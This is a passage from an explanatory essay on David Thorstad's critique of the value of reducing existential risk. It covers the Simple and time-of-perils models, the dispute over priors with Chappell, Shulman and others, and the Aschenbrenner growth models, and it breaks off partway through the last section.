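# David Thorstad's "High Risk, Low Reward" and the time-of-perils critique of the value of reducing existential risk

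## The claim under challenge and the models with constant risk

*High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), by the philosopher David Thorstad, is about the value of reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many people who work on such risks believe that the danger this century is high and that reducing it is worth vastly more than most other good causes. Thorstad argues that the first belief weakens the case for the second, even though a likely disaster usually deserves more attention than an unlikely one. If the danger is high now and stays high, humanity will probably die out within the next few centuries even if it survives this one, so preventing a catastrophe now gains only a little extra time.

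### Background to the argument

Much of the concern with extinction goes back to a thought experiment in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's people with one that kills everyone. He held that the second would be many times worse, although its death toll is only slightly higher, because survivors of the first could rebuild over some centuries and humanity might then go on for a very long time.

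Later writers combined this thought with expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the future could contain enormous numbers of good lives, even a very small cut in the probability of extinction has a large expected value. Thorstad uses the name "astronomical value thesis" for the resulting claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. He sets no numerical threshold for "astronomical". The thesis is one of the main supports for longtermism, the view that in the most important decisions today, the best options are best mainly because of their effects on the far future.

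Thorstad calls the belief in high danger existential risk pessimism, and he sets the risk at 20% this century, which is close to some well-known estimates. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date. Both estimates cover only this century. The models in this section also apply the 20% risk to every later century, a much stronger assumption that many pessimists reject.

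The underlying model comes from Ord, with further work by Thomas Adamczewski. Thorstad first extended it in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a March 2022 working paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford. The time of perils hypothesis is that risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level and stay there if humanity survives. Thorstad calls this hypothesis "probably false" in the working paper's abstract. In the journal article, published online in August 2023, he keeps the same core models but claims, more cautiously, that the hypothesis lacks good support.

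Other critics of the astronomical value thesis attack its decision theory or its ethics. They may deny that tiny probabilities of huge gains should govern our choices, or that creating additional happy people makes the world better. Thorstad grants both of these claims. His argument is compatible with standard expected utility theory and with totalism, the view that the value of an outcome is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives in it. The remaining dispute is about how long the future will be, how good it will be, and how much an action today can change it.

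### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from three assumptions. Every century of human existence has the same value, v. Every century carries the same risk r, meaning the probability of existential catastrophe given that humanity has survived to the century's start. And every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which nothing of value happens. (He adds in a footnote that separating extinction from other existential catastrophes would not make risk reduction more important.)

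Humanity survives i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, and a century counts only if humanity gets through it. The expected value of the world, V[W], is therefore a geometric series:

V[W] = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% this comes to 4v, the value of four centuries like ours. At 0.1% it comes to 999v.

Now suppose that an action X cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves all later risks alone. The probability of surviving this century goes up by fr. If humanity does survive, it gets this century and the expected value of everything afterwards, which is v + v(1 − r)/r, or simply v/r. The value of the action is the product of the two:

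V[X] = fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out. Halving a 20% risk raises the value of the world from 4v to 4.5v, and halving a 2% risk raises it from 49v to 49.5v. In the more dangerous world, the action increases the chance of survival by ten times as much, but survival is worth a tenth as much (5v against 50v).

So pessimism makes no difference on this model, and removing this century's risk altogether is worth v at most. That is still a great deal by ordinary standards, since a 10% cut is worth as much as ten years of the whole world's existence. But it no longer outweighs every other consideration, and small cuts have small value. Thorstad's example is an action that lowers the risk by one trillionth, which is worth a trillionth of a century, or roughly a hundredth of one life if a century holds about ten billion lives. Lifting several people out of poverty may well do more good.

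Most of the other results follow from an identity in the article's appendix:

V[X] = V[W] × fr/(1 − r)

V[W] already contains the factor (1 − r), the chance of surviving this century. Dividing by it gives the value of the future if humanity survives the century, and multiplying by fr gives the share of that value which the action adds. This holds whatever later centuries are worth and however dangerous they are, provided the total is finite and the action affects only this century's risk. With r = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the multiplier is one fortieth. A pessimist who claims that a 10% cut is worth a million centuries therefore needs the future to have an expected value of forty million centuries, after accounting for the risk that it ends early.

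### Percentage points, growth and lasting reductions

One objection to the Simple Model is that it compares proportional cuts in risk. Going from 20% to 10% may be much harder than going from 2% to 1%, so perhaps we should compare cuts of equal size in percentage points. Let f now stand for an absolute cut, from r to r − f. Thorstad shows that this cut is worth fv/r. A cut of one percentage point is therefore worth 0.05v if the risk starts at 20% and 0.5v if it starts at 2%, which weakens the pessimist's case. The value of a cut still cannot exceed v, because f cannot exceed r.

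Neither version includes costs. If a given budget removes the same fraction of the risk at any level, pessimism about risk doesn't affect the case for spending the money, and if it removes the same number of percentage points, pessimism weakens that case. Pessimism would strengthen it only if high risks were proportionally easier to cut. That could be true of a neglected danger with cheap remedies, but it would need evidence for each intervention.

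A more serious complaint is that future centuries may be better than ours, with more people living longer and happier lives. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the i-th century is worth i times v, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth i² times v. A relative cut f this century is then worth fv/r and fv(2 − r)/r² respectively. In an appendix he adds cubic growth, with an eye to a scenario of Christian Tarsney's in which humanity spreads through space at constant speed in all directions, so that the volume it has settled grows with the cube of time. For a 10% cut, Thorstad reports these values:

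| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | about 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v | about 75 billion v |

If later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones, reducing existential risk is worth more at any level of risk, but the increase is much larger when risk is low. Under quadratic growth, someone who puts the risk at 0.2% a century should value the same proportional cut about 11,000 times as highly as someone who puts it at 20%. This is because the most valuable centuries are far in the future, and at 20% risk humanity has only about a one in ten chance of surviving ten centuries.

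The remaining change is to let the action reduce risk in later centuries too. Removing all risk for the next N centuries adds only N times v, because after them humanity faces the same prospects as before. Thorstad then supposes, very generously, that an action cuts the risk by the fraction f in every century there will ever be. Its value is

V[X] = (f/(1 − f)) × (v/r)

At 20% risk, a permanent 10% cut is worth five-ninths of v, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45v. The value grows without bound as f approaches 1. Thorstad replies that he knows of no proposed intervention that could permanently eliminate existential risk.

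Here too the value is inversely proportional to r, but this description can mislead when the reduction is lasting. Riley Harris (2023), in *Summary*, a digest of the article for the Global Priorities Institute, points out that permanently reducing risk to a given level is worth about the same wherever the risk began. A permanent cut to 0.1% is worth 995v if risk starts at 20% and 900v if it starts at 1%. The pessimist, who starts from the higher figure, faces a harder task because the cut must remove 99.5% of the risk rather than 90%.

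### If value rises early and fast

The growth in the table is gradual. Under linear growth, a century is worth a thousand times as much as ours only after a thousand centuries. Thorstad's appendix also models exponential growth, with each century worth *a* times the one before. The expected value is then finite only if *a*(1 − *r*) is less than 1. With growth of 20% a century and a risk of 20%, a 10% cut is worth just 0.6*v*. The appendix calls this 20% "annual" growth, but the sum runs over centuries and the figures fit only growth per century.

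The slip matters because annual growth at rates familiar from economics completely changes the answer. At 2% a year, value multiplies by about 7.2 each century. Even with a survival chance of 0.8, each term in the sum is nearly six times the last, so the total is infinite. At 20% risk, any annual growth rate above roughly 0.22% has the same result.

Thorstad answers that indefinite exponential growth is implausible. It has lasted only a few centuries, after millions of years without it, and if income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10^100 dollars within 110 centuries. He adds that wellbeing does not rise in proportion to wealth. Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad, who doubts that Musk's wellbeing is a million times higher.

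This argument rules out endless growth, but it is much weaker against growth that is fast for a while and then stops. Suppose that this century is worth v, every later century is worth K times as much, and the risk is 20% in each. A 10% cut in this century's risk adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it, and survival has an expected value of v + 4Kv. The cut is therefore worth 0.02v + 0.08Kv, or about 0.08Kv when K is large. If K is a billion, that equals the value of 80 million centuries like this one, even though the risk in later centuries stays at 20%. Pessimism about risk also matters much less here, since at a risk of 0.2% the same 10% cut would be worth about 0.1Kv, only a quarter more.

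So a pessimist can defend the astronomical value thesis without predicting safety, and the article's growth models, which all start slowly or grow forever, do not cover this defence. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the point informally in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), which responds to a different paper by Thorstad. Even a spacefaring civilisation that was bound to destroy itself after 10,000 years might create enormous value per year before then, for example by running large numbers of happy digital minds. Very rapid settlement of space would similarly raise the total value.

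In his appendix, Thorstad replies to the idea of expansion into space, and his replies also bear on a sudden jump. He writes that the best demographic models project a shrinking human population, and that more resources no longer quickly lead to more people. Only a civilisation unusually intent on expansion would set out in every direction at once and keep going for many centuries. The expansion would also have to begin soon, because otherwise humanity will probably not survive long enough to see it.

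The strength of the last reply depends on how long the jump is delayed. With K at a billion and the risk at 20%, a 10% cut is still worth about 11 million v if the jump comes after ten centuries. After fifty centuries it is worth about 1,400v, and after a hundred the jump adds only 0.02v. The reply is therefore strong against arguments that rely on a slow spread across the galaxy, but weak against those that rely on a transformation within the next few hundred years. The demographic reply is also incomplete, because projections of human birth rates are little help in estimating how many digital minds there might be.

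Bentham's Bulldog argues that a maximally populous future need not be likely, because giving it a 1% chance lowers the expected value by only two orders of magnitude, which hardly matters when the numbers are so large. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, objects that such percentages come without evidence. He argues that one could make countless strong claims about the far future, and since most of them exclude one another, most must have tiny probabilities. His example is a "time of carols", a future in which all people are bound and made to listen to Christmas carols endlessly. He says he would readily give this a probability below 10^−100.

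Thorstad is right that a large payoff is no evidence for the scenario in which it occurs. But the jump in value matters even at a very low credence. With K at a billion from the next century on, a credence of one in 80 million is enough to make a 10% cut in risk worth a whole century, and a credence of 1% makes it worth 800,000 centuries. To bring the value down to the Simple Model's level, he would have to argue that a jump of this size is about as improbable as winning a large lottery, and his remarks on demography and delay do not show that.

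### Rethink Priorities' extended model

Arvo Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, explores these assumptions most fully. Its model works in years instead of centuries and combines five patterns of value with four patterns of risk, which makes twenty scenarios. It also adds a variable for persistence, the number of years for which an action keeps the risk down. Thorstad treats persistence only at its extremes.

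One of the patterns of value is logistic growth, which is fast for a time and then levels off at a ceiling. It is a smoother version of the jump described above and leads to the same conclusion. Muñoz Morán evaluates an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years, when the underlying risk is constant at the equivalent of about 20% a century. If value is also constant, the action is worth 0.0005 years of the present world, or a little over four hours. It is worth about four months under cubic growth and 180 years under logistic growth, some 360,000 times the constant-value figure. The logistic figure depends on the chosen ceiling and timing, and Muñoz Morán warns that there is very little data for choosing them.

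All twenty scenarios give finite values, even in a universe that lasts forever. Muñoz Morán proves this whenever risk settles at a level above zero and value either levels off or grows as a power of time. The proof does not cover uncapped exponential growth or risk that decays to zero.

How long the action's effect lasts also matters, though with diminishing returns. At constant value and constant risk, extending the effect from five years to fifty makes the action almost ten times as valuable. Extending it from 500 years to 2,000 raises the value by less than half, because humanity may well be gone before the later years arrive. Muñoz Morán doubts that real interventions last more than about fifty years, since politics and technology change and somebody else would probably have taken a similar step before long. If that is right, Thorstad's assumption that the action cuts risk in every future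 century is very generous.

Rethink Priorities' own summary, *How bad would human extinction be?*, concludes that vast value appears only in certain scenarios, each of which rests on many assumptions. With persistence held fixed, the value of the same action varies by about eight orders of magnitude across the twenty scenarios. The values for short-lived actions are highest when growth is cubic and risk is high now but falls later.

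## How a fall in risk changes the result, and how likely it must be

Most people who think humanity is in great danger this century do not expect the danger to last forever. They think new technology has given humanity the power to destroy itself before it has learnt to manage that power, and that the risk will fall if humanity learns in time. The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations on many planets reach this stage and only some survive it.

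### The time of perils model

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad models the fall in risk as a single step. Risk stays at r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops to r_l for good. An action X that cuts this century's risk by the fraction f is then worth

V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE

where V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l is the expected value of a future that begins at the lower risk.

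As before, the action raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. The first term is the extra value expected during the perilous centuries. It is always less than fv, so it is never large. The second term is the extra value expected after those centuries. To reach that time, humanity must also survive the other N − 1 perilous centuries, which has probability (1 − r)^(N−1).

Suppose that the perilous period lasts two centuries, with a 20% risk in each, and that the risk is 0.01% a century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by 10% raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points, and humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the next century. The safe future is worth 9,999v, so the second term, the gain from that future, is 0.02 × 0.8 × 9,999v, or about 160v. The first term, the gain from the perilous centuries, is only 0.036v.

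Thorstad gives these values for a 10% cut when the risk in the perilous period is 20%:

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

(His text pairs the figure of 160v with a later risk of 0.1%, but this is a slip, as the formula and his own table show.)

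Each extra perilous century multiplies the second term by 0.8, so that term halves about every three centuries. The later risk must also be very low for the cut to be worth much. If risk falls from 20% to 1% a century, the cut is still worth only 1.6v. At a risk of 0.01% a century, the safe future lasts about a million years on average.

Thorstad illustrates the importance of a short perilous period with two cases. In the first, you have a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but if you survive you will probably have a long and happy life. It makes sense to spend a great deal on getting through the weekend. In the second, you face the same daily risk for a whole year. You will almost certainly die whatever you do, so it makes more sense to make your remaining time as happy as possible. These two cases differ more sharply than most of the scenarios in the table, though. You have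 a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and less than a one in 10^35 chance of surviving the year. Humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten perilous centuries and about a 1% chance of surviving twenty.

The model also shows a limit to Thorstad's main claim, that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk. For a given proportional cut, the second term rises with r until r reaches 1/N. With two perilous centuries and a very low later risk, cutting risk by a tenth is worth about eight times as much when the risk is 20% as when it is 2%. With twenty perilous centuries, the same cut is worth only about a fifth as much at the higher risk. So a pessimist who expects safety soon is right to think that high risk makes reducing it more valuable, at least if proportional cuts are equally easy at both levels. If the cuts are equal in percentage points instead, higher risk never makes them more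 valuable.

### What a small credence is worth

Nobody knows that risk will fall this way, so we must weight the values in the table by the probability that it does. A 1% credence in the 160v scenario adds 1.6v to the value of a 10% cut. That is sixteen times what the cut is worth on the Simple Model, but still less than the value of two centuries. If the later risk is one in a hundred million instead, the cut is worth 1.6 million v in that scenario, and a 1% credence adds about 16,000v. With two perilous centuries, the scenario adds about 0.016v multiplied by the ratio of the credence to the later risk. Whether a 1% credence is enough therefore depends on how low the risk will go.

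Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI and existential risk, thinks the credence should be much higher than 1%. He first made his case against another essay that assumed a constant long-run rate of catastrophe, but it applies equally to Thorstad's model. He thinks a civilisation that survives the next few centuries has a more than 50% chance of reaching a stable state in which its technology and institutions block the main threats. He puts the risk in that state at around one in a million per century, leaving aside strange possibilities such as our living in a simulation that is shut down. If a civilisation that survives two perilous centuries has a 50% chance of reaching this state, a 10% cut is worth about 8,000v.

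To bring the contribution of this scenario down to 1v, someone who disagrees with Shulman about the chance of safety would have to be more than 99.99% sure that humanity will not reach such a state.

Shulman supports his reply with a result by the economist Martin Weitzman about discount rates, which set how much less a benefit counts the later it comes. If we are unsure which discount rate is right, the rate to use over very long periods is close to the lowest plausible one, because higher rates reduce such distant benefits to almost nothing. Risk after the perilous period works in the same way. Suppose that this later risk has a 99% chance of being 1% per century and a 1% chance of being one in a million. The average is about 1%, and a 10% cut would be worth roughly 1.6v if we used that average. The correct expected value is about 162v, nearly all of which comes from the unlikely low-risk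 case.

But this does not help if we are unsure only about the size of a constant risk. Suppose that the risk is either 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century, with equal probability. The expected value of the future is about 500v, almost all of it from the safer case. If humanity survived fifty centuries, people could then be nearly certain that they were in the safer case, so the risk would seem to them to have fallen. Yet cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.1v in both cases, because a constant risk cancels out on the Simple Model. The expected value of the cut is therefore 0.1v, however we divide our credence among constant risks.

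Multiplying the average increase in the chance of survival by the average value of survival gives about 5v, which is fifty times too high. It wrongly combines the large reduction in risk from the dangerous case with the long future from the safe one. Shulman's reply works because he expects later risk to be lower than present risk, and uncertainty about the level of risk would not be enough to support it.

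This calculation assumes that every century has the same value. If value grows, a proportional cut is worth more where the constant risk is lower, and uncertainty about the risk does raise the cut's average value. Under quadratic growth, the same even split makes a 10% cut worth about 100,000v, nearly all of it from the case where the risk is 0.1%. That would support the astronomical value thesis, but only because pessimism might be false.

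### A gradual fall in risk

For humanity to have a fair chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in most of those centuries must be tiny, but the risk in the Nth century need only fall in proportion to 1/N. Someone who believes that risk falls at this rate never has to call extinction in a given century far less likely than humanity's record of survival suggests. A participant in the online debate about the hypothesis had objected that a long future requires absurd confidence about particular centuries, but withdrew the objection after noticing that risk could fall this slowly.

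Suppose the risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 in the one after that, and so on. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 4/(n + 4). Humanity will certainly die out in the end, but the sum of these chances has no upper limit, so the expected length of the future is infinite.

At constant value, however, the sum grows so slowly that this hardly matters. Over the first billion years it is only about 58v, which makes a 10% cut in this century's risk worth about 1.5v. The result depends heavily on how fast risk falls. If the risk starts at 20% but later approaches half of 1/n in the nth century, the same cut is worth about 210v over the same period. Growth in value matters even more. If risk follows the original pattern but value grows linearly, the cut is worth about a million v. A slow decline in risk can therefore support the astronomical value thesis, but only if value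 also grows.

### The dispute over priors

In 2022, answering a reader of his working paper online, Thorstad agreed that a one-in-a-million credence in a strong version of the hypothesis, with a very short perilous period followed by very low risk, would give reducing existential risk astronomical value on many assumptions. The result depends heavily on the other assumptions, however. With constant value and two perilous centuries, a one-in-a-million credence in a later risk of one in a hundred million adds only 1.6v.

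He attached four qualifications. One was that accepting such a low credence lowers the longtermist's estimate by six orders of magnitude, and other objections could lower it further. Another was that the form of the hypothesis matters. Risk might fall by four orders of magnitude but rise again from time to time, since humanity will keep inventing dangerous technologies and will sometimes have reckless leaders. If the later risk is 0.01% but returns to 20% in one century out of every hundred, the 160v in the table falls to less than 8v.

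Thorstad also said that longtermists must still argue for the time-of-perils hypothesis, even if they need only a small credence in it. He considered its prior probability, meaning its probability before specific arguments, very low. Under the hypothesis, existential risk has recently risen and is still rising, but will soon drop almost to nothing and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like this. He thought that most people, without a reason to expect such a path, would give it less than one chance in a million, and perhaps less than one in a billion.

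Several readers thought this far too confident. One argued that risk cannot always have been as high as 20% a century, because we would almost certainly not have survived. A pessimist must therefore believe that risk rose sharply from a low level, and the open question is whether it will stay high or fall again. The rise is much of what makes the time of perils surprising, and the pessimist has already accepted it. The same reader offered Thorstad a bet at 2,000 to 1 that within ten years he would come to think the hypothesis more likely than not.

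Another participant defended a low prior, though not as low as Thorstad's, for three reasons. If large changes in risk are rare, we should expect the present level to persist. If risk drifts at random or swings up and down, it will also spend a lot of time at high levels. And the strong version of the hypothesis is only one of the ways risk might fall. The first reader partly agreed, accepting that priors alone might justify between 90% and 99.9% confidence that the hypothesis is false, but no more.

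History gives some support to a moderate fall in risk. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the natural risk of existential catastrophe, from causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about one in ten thousand per century. If humanity removed the dangers it has created and returned to that level after two centuries, it would be in the 160v scenario. Even a 10% credence in this would add only 16v. The much larger values require risk to fall far below anything in humanity's past, and the historical record offers no support for that. So the reader's argument makes Thorstad's one in a billion look too low for a return to natural levels of risk, but it gives much less support to the larger falls that longtermists most need.

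### Chappell's objection and the "nontrivial probability gambit"

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *X-risk agnosticism* that we should give some credence to futures in which the risk varies, including a time of perils, as well as to constant risk. He extended this to a general point about expected value in his October 2025 essay *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. Even if a model on which little is at stake deserves 99% credence, the other 1% can make the expected stakes extremely high, unless that 1% includes possible losses large enough to cancel the gains.

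Chappell used Thorstad's work as an example of the mistake. He objected that neither Thorstad's verdict of "probably false" in the working paper nor his verdict of "inconclusive" in the later article is enough to undermine the astronomical value thesis. To do that, Chappell argued, Thorstad would have to show that the time-of-perils hypothesis is vanishingly unlikely.

Chappell is right about the arithmetic. A hypothesis with a probability of 40% is probably false, but a 40% credence in the 160v scenario still adds 64v to the expected value. Thorstad's online remarks in 2022 show that he understood this. But in the article he never says how low the credence has to be for his conclusion to follow.

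Thorstad replied in December 2025 with *Epistemics (Part 10)*. He uses the term "nontrivial probability gambit" for assigning a disputed claim a modest probability, such as 1%, without new evidence, and then relying on how much value would be at stake if the claim were true. He compares this with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The standard objection is that one can equally well imagine a god who punishes believers. Similarly, one can counter the time of perils with a "time of carols", Thorstad's imagined future of compulsory Christmas music, or a "time of Carol", in which a dictator of that name tortures everyone for a very long time. Thorstad thinks that inventing more scenarios on each side would settle nothing, and that we have to argue about how plausible each one is.

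He also spells out how much a strong version of the hypothesis asserts:

- Existential risk is now very high, perhaps 10–20% this century.
- It will fall quickly within a few centuries.
- It will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude.
- It will then stay low, without exception, for something like a million or a billion years.

A pessimist already accepts the first claim. If each of the other three has a probability of 10%, given the ones before it, then together they have a probability of one in a thousand. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and risk falls by five orders of magnitude from 20%, a 10% cut is worth about 8,000v, so a one-in-a-thousand probability adds 8v. If each claim instead has a probability of 1%, they add 0.008v. But the later claims may be much more probable given the earlier ones, because whatever could reduce risk ten-thousandfold might also keep it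 down.

Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said that he had used the 1% figure as an illustration, and that his aim was to expose a faulty inference from "probably false" to "low expected value". He accepts that someone may sincerely think the probability negligible, but denies that this is the default view that others must argue against. Thorstad responded that academic philosophers already understand how uncertainty works. He says he leaves his own probabilities out of his papers because his arguments don't establish any particular figure. He calls the case for the hypothesis inconclusive and lets readers decide how weak it is.

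This defence leaves a gap in the article's argument. If its arguments establish no particular probability for the hypothesis, they do not show that the probability is low enough to refute the astronomical value thesis. A reader who starts with a 5% credence in the hypothesis and finds the case for it inconclusive may well stay near 5%.

The time of carols is also a poor comparison, as some participants in the exchange pointed out. Almost nobody wants that future, whereas most people want humanity to survive and some of them work towards it. Risk could also become low in many ways. Even if each detailed story about the far future is very improbable, the time of perils hypothesis covers many such stories, so it can be much more probable than any one of them.

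### "Shedding zeroes"

This objection is part of a wider strategy that Thorstad calls "shedding zeroes", which he pursues in *Beyond Longtermism*, a book manuscript he described in December 2025. Longtermists often claim that their best projects are many orders of magnitude better than the alternatives. Thorstad tries to remove those orders of magnitude through a series of separate objections. In his 2022 illustration, a longtermist project starts out 10^15 times as good as its best rival. A credence of 10^−5 in the time of perils reduces this to 10^10. Doubts about the right moral theory, and about whether the future will be good at all, then reduce it further. Each time a longtermist answers an objection with another small probability, the project's advantage is multiplied by that probability too.

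Bentham's Bulldog replies that the number of possible future people is too large for this to work. Suppose there is a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible at all, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity before it reaches that point. Together these chances divide the value of preventing a catastrophe by only 100. The blogger starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10^52 happy people. Even with a 0.01% chance that this figure is right, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10^20 would add 10^28 lives in expectation, or 10^26 after dividing by 100.

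Most of these zeroes come from assumptions about population. If later risk is one in a hundred million per century and each century holds ten billion lives, roughly as ours does, the safe future contains about 10^18 lives. The other 34 orders of magnitude require far larger populations, such as huge numbers of digital minds. Thorstad's strategy is therefore quite strong against a longtermist who expects lasting safety but little growth, but much weaker against one who assigns even a small probability to Bostrom's figure.

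Thorstad can answer the second kind of longtermist by appealing to the view that we should ignore sufficiently small probabilities, however large the payoff. He cites two proposed thresholds, Borel's one in a million and Bradley Monton's more recent 5 × 10^−16. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two leading defenders of longtermism, think it plausible that a billion dollars of well-chosen spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. That chance is far above Monton's threshold. Multiplying it by a one-in-a-million credence in the time of perils gives 10^−11, and further doubts amounting to another factor of a million would take it below the threshold. This argument goes beyond the 2023 article, in which Thorstad grants his opponents standard expected utility theory.

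Bentham's Bulldog also thinks that the expected value of the future is infinite, because there is some chance that our descendants could create infinitely many happy minds. Removing any finite number of zeroes from the estimate would then make no difference. In a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad doubts that humans can create infinite value, because they can only ever affect a finite region of space. He adds that tiny chances of infinite value make the worry about small probabilities worse, and that decision theory for infinite values is still too unsettled to rely on. Another problem for Bentham's Bulldog is that if any chance of an infinite payoff gives an action infinite expected value, then almost everything we do has infinite expected value, including giving money to the poor.

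## Whether wisdom, wealth or space settlement would make humanity safe

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad asks why we should expect risk to fall as soon, as far and for as long as the pessimist needs. The pessimist's own reasoning seems to count against such a fall, because if new technology makes risk high now, later technology will probably be more powerful still. Thorstad examines three reasons to expect risk to fall anyway: humanity may grow wiser, grow richer or spread to other planets. He finds all three inconclusive.

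### Wisdom

Sagan thought humanity's power had outgrown its wisdom, and we would destroy ourselves if this went on. Ord agrees, and treats humanity as a single agent that is still very young. As it matures, it may acquire what he calls civilisational virtues, such as prudence, patience, compassion and unity. These belong to humanity as a whole, so they could grow even if the average person became no wiser. Nick Bostrom wrote that an optimist could expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century as prejudices recede and people get used to thinking about global risks.

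Thorstad complains that nobody explains why these virtues should grow quickly, or how they would cut risk by several orders of magnitude. He tries to supply the missing explanation for two of them, unity and patience. If a country with 5% of the world's people cares only about its own citizens, a world government would care about twenty times as many people, so it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. Some governments have become more patient by setting up citizens' assemblies or commissioners to speak for future generations, but voters may well reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

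A twentyfold rise in the incentive need not produce a twentyfold fall in risk. If risk is inversely proportional to spending on safety, a government that values survival twenty times as highly will spend only about 4.5 times as much (the square root of twenty), and risk will fall by the same factor. Even if risk did fall twentyfold after two perilous centuries, from 20% to 1% a century, a 10% cut in risk today would be worth only 1.6v.

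But this limit covers only one effect of unity. Countries also build dangerous weapons because they fear one another. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion, observed that fear of conquest can push a country into technology that endangers everyone, however rich it is. A world government, or a treaty with reliable inspections, could remove much of that motive, and the resulting fall in risk would not depend on shares of world population. This seems to me a better argument for unity than the one Thorstad answers. But it gives no reason to expect such a government within two or three centuries, or for it to last thousands of years, and small groups could go on making pathogens in the meantime.

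### Wealth

The economic argument is that humanity need only become richer to be safe. Some economists think that pollution rises as a poor country industrialises and falls once it is rich, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) extended the idea to existential risk, and Thorstad discusses the paper's 2020 version.

In the model, people work or do research in one of two sectors. One produces consumption goods and the other produces safety, which includes secure laboratories, pollution control and arms treaties. Aschenbrenner assumes that the hazard rate, the risk per unit of time, is

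δ_t = δ̄ × C_t^ε × H_t^(−β)

Here C is total consumption, H is total safety output and δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall level of risk. A 1% increase in consumption raises risk by about ε%, and a 1% increase in safety output lowers it by about β%.

If society always assigns the same share of its people to work on safety, both outputs grow at the same rate, and each 1% of growth changes the risk by about ε − β per cent. Growth alone then drives the risk towards zero if β is larger, but if ε is larger, the risk rises without limit and catastrophe is certain.

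The Kuznets curve can appear when ε is moderately larger than β and society can change the shares. Extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer, and the parameter γ measures how quickly its value falls. Doubling consumption divides the value of one more unit by 2^γ, so by four if γ is 2. When γ is above 1, people are willing to give up a growing share of their consumption to stay alive as they get richer. They move workers and scientists into safety, and the risk rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. They do this even if they are selfish and impatient, because they are protecting their own increasingly comfortable lives. But if ε is far above β and research quickly gets harder, no such shift is enough to prevent a catastrophe.

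Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he doubts that consumption drives the risks pessimists fear most. Consumption causes climate change, but engineered pandemics and hostile AI come from advances in technology. Replacing consumption with technology in the equation would not obviously preserve the result, because technology is an input to production in the model, and a proof about an output may not hold for an input.

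Safety research can also be dangerous. Stockpiled food would help after an asteroid strike, but full protection requires the ability to deflect large asteroids. Ord and other pessimists oppose developing deflection technology because they think its mining and military uses would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away. Moving scientists into safety research could therefore raise the risk here.

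Thorstad's remaining objection is that Aschenbrenner assumes an optimal division of resources. Safety is a global public good, so a country that pays for it receives only a fraction of the benefit and would rather leave it to others. Short election cycles and cognitive biases worsen the problem. Andrew Leigh, an Australian minister and economist, adds in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that firms profit from new capabilities, while much of the gain from safety goes to their rivals and to future generations.

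The shortfall appears to be large. Leigh cites calculations by the economist Charles Jones in which spending 1% of GDP a year on AI risk can make sense even for people who care nothing about future generations. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its output. That figure leaves out the cost of regulation and much spending on smaller disasters, but it would have to be thousands of times too low to close the gap.

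### When technology drives the risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the earlier model so that risk depends on technology itself. They start without any policy. Technology, A, keeps advancing, and each level of it carries its own risk per year, δ(A). Cumulative risk is

X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

where Ȧ is the speed of progress, so that 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level. The chance of long-term survival is e^(−X). Faster progress shortens the stay at every level, so it lowers X if X is finite. If X is infinite, a temporary acceleration changes nothing, because catastrophe is certain either way. Stopping for good at any level that carries some risk also makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The risk might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear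 standoffs again.

This gives no reason to expect risk to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a government that can give up consumption for safety. It chooses the fraction x of potential consumption that people keep, so that C = Ax, and the hazard rate becomes

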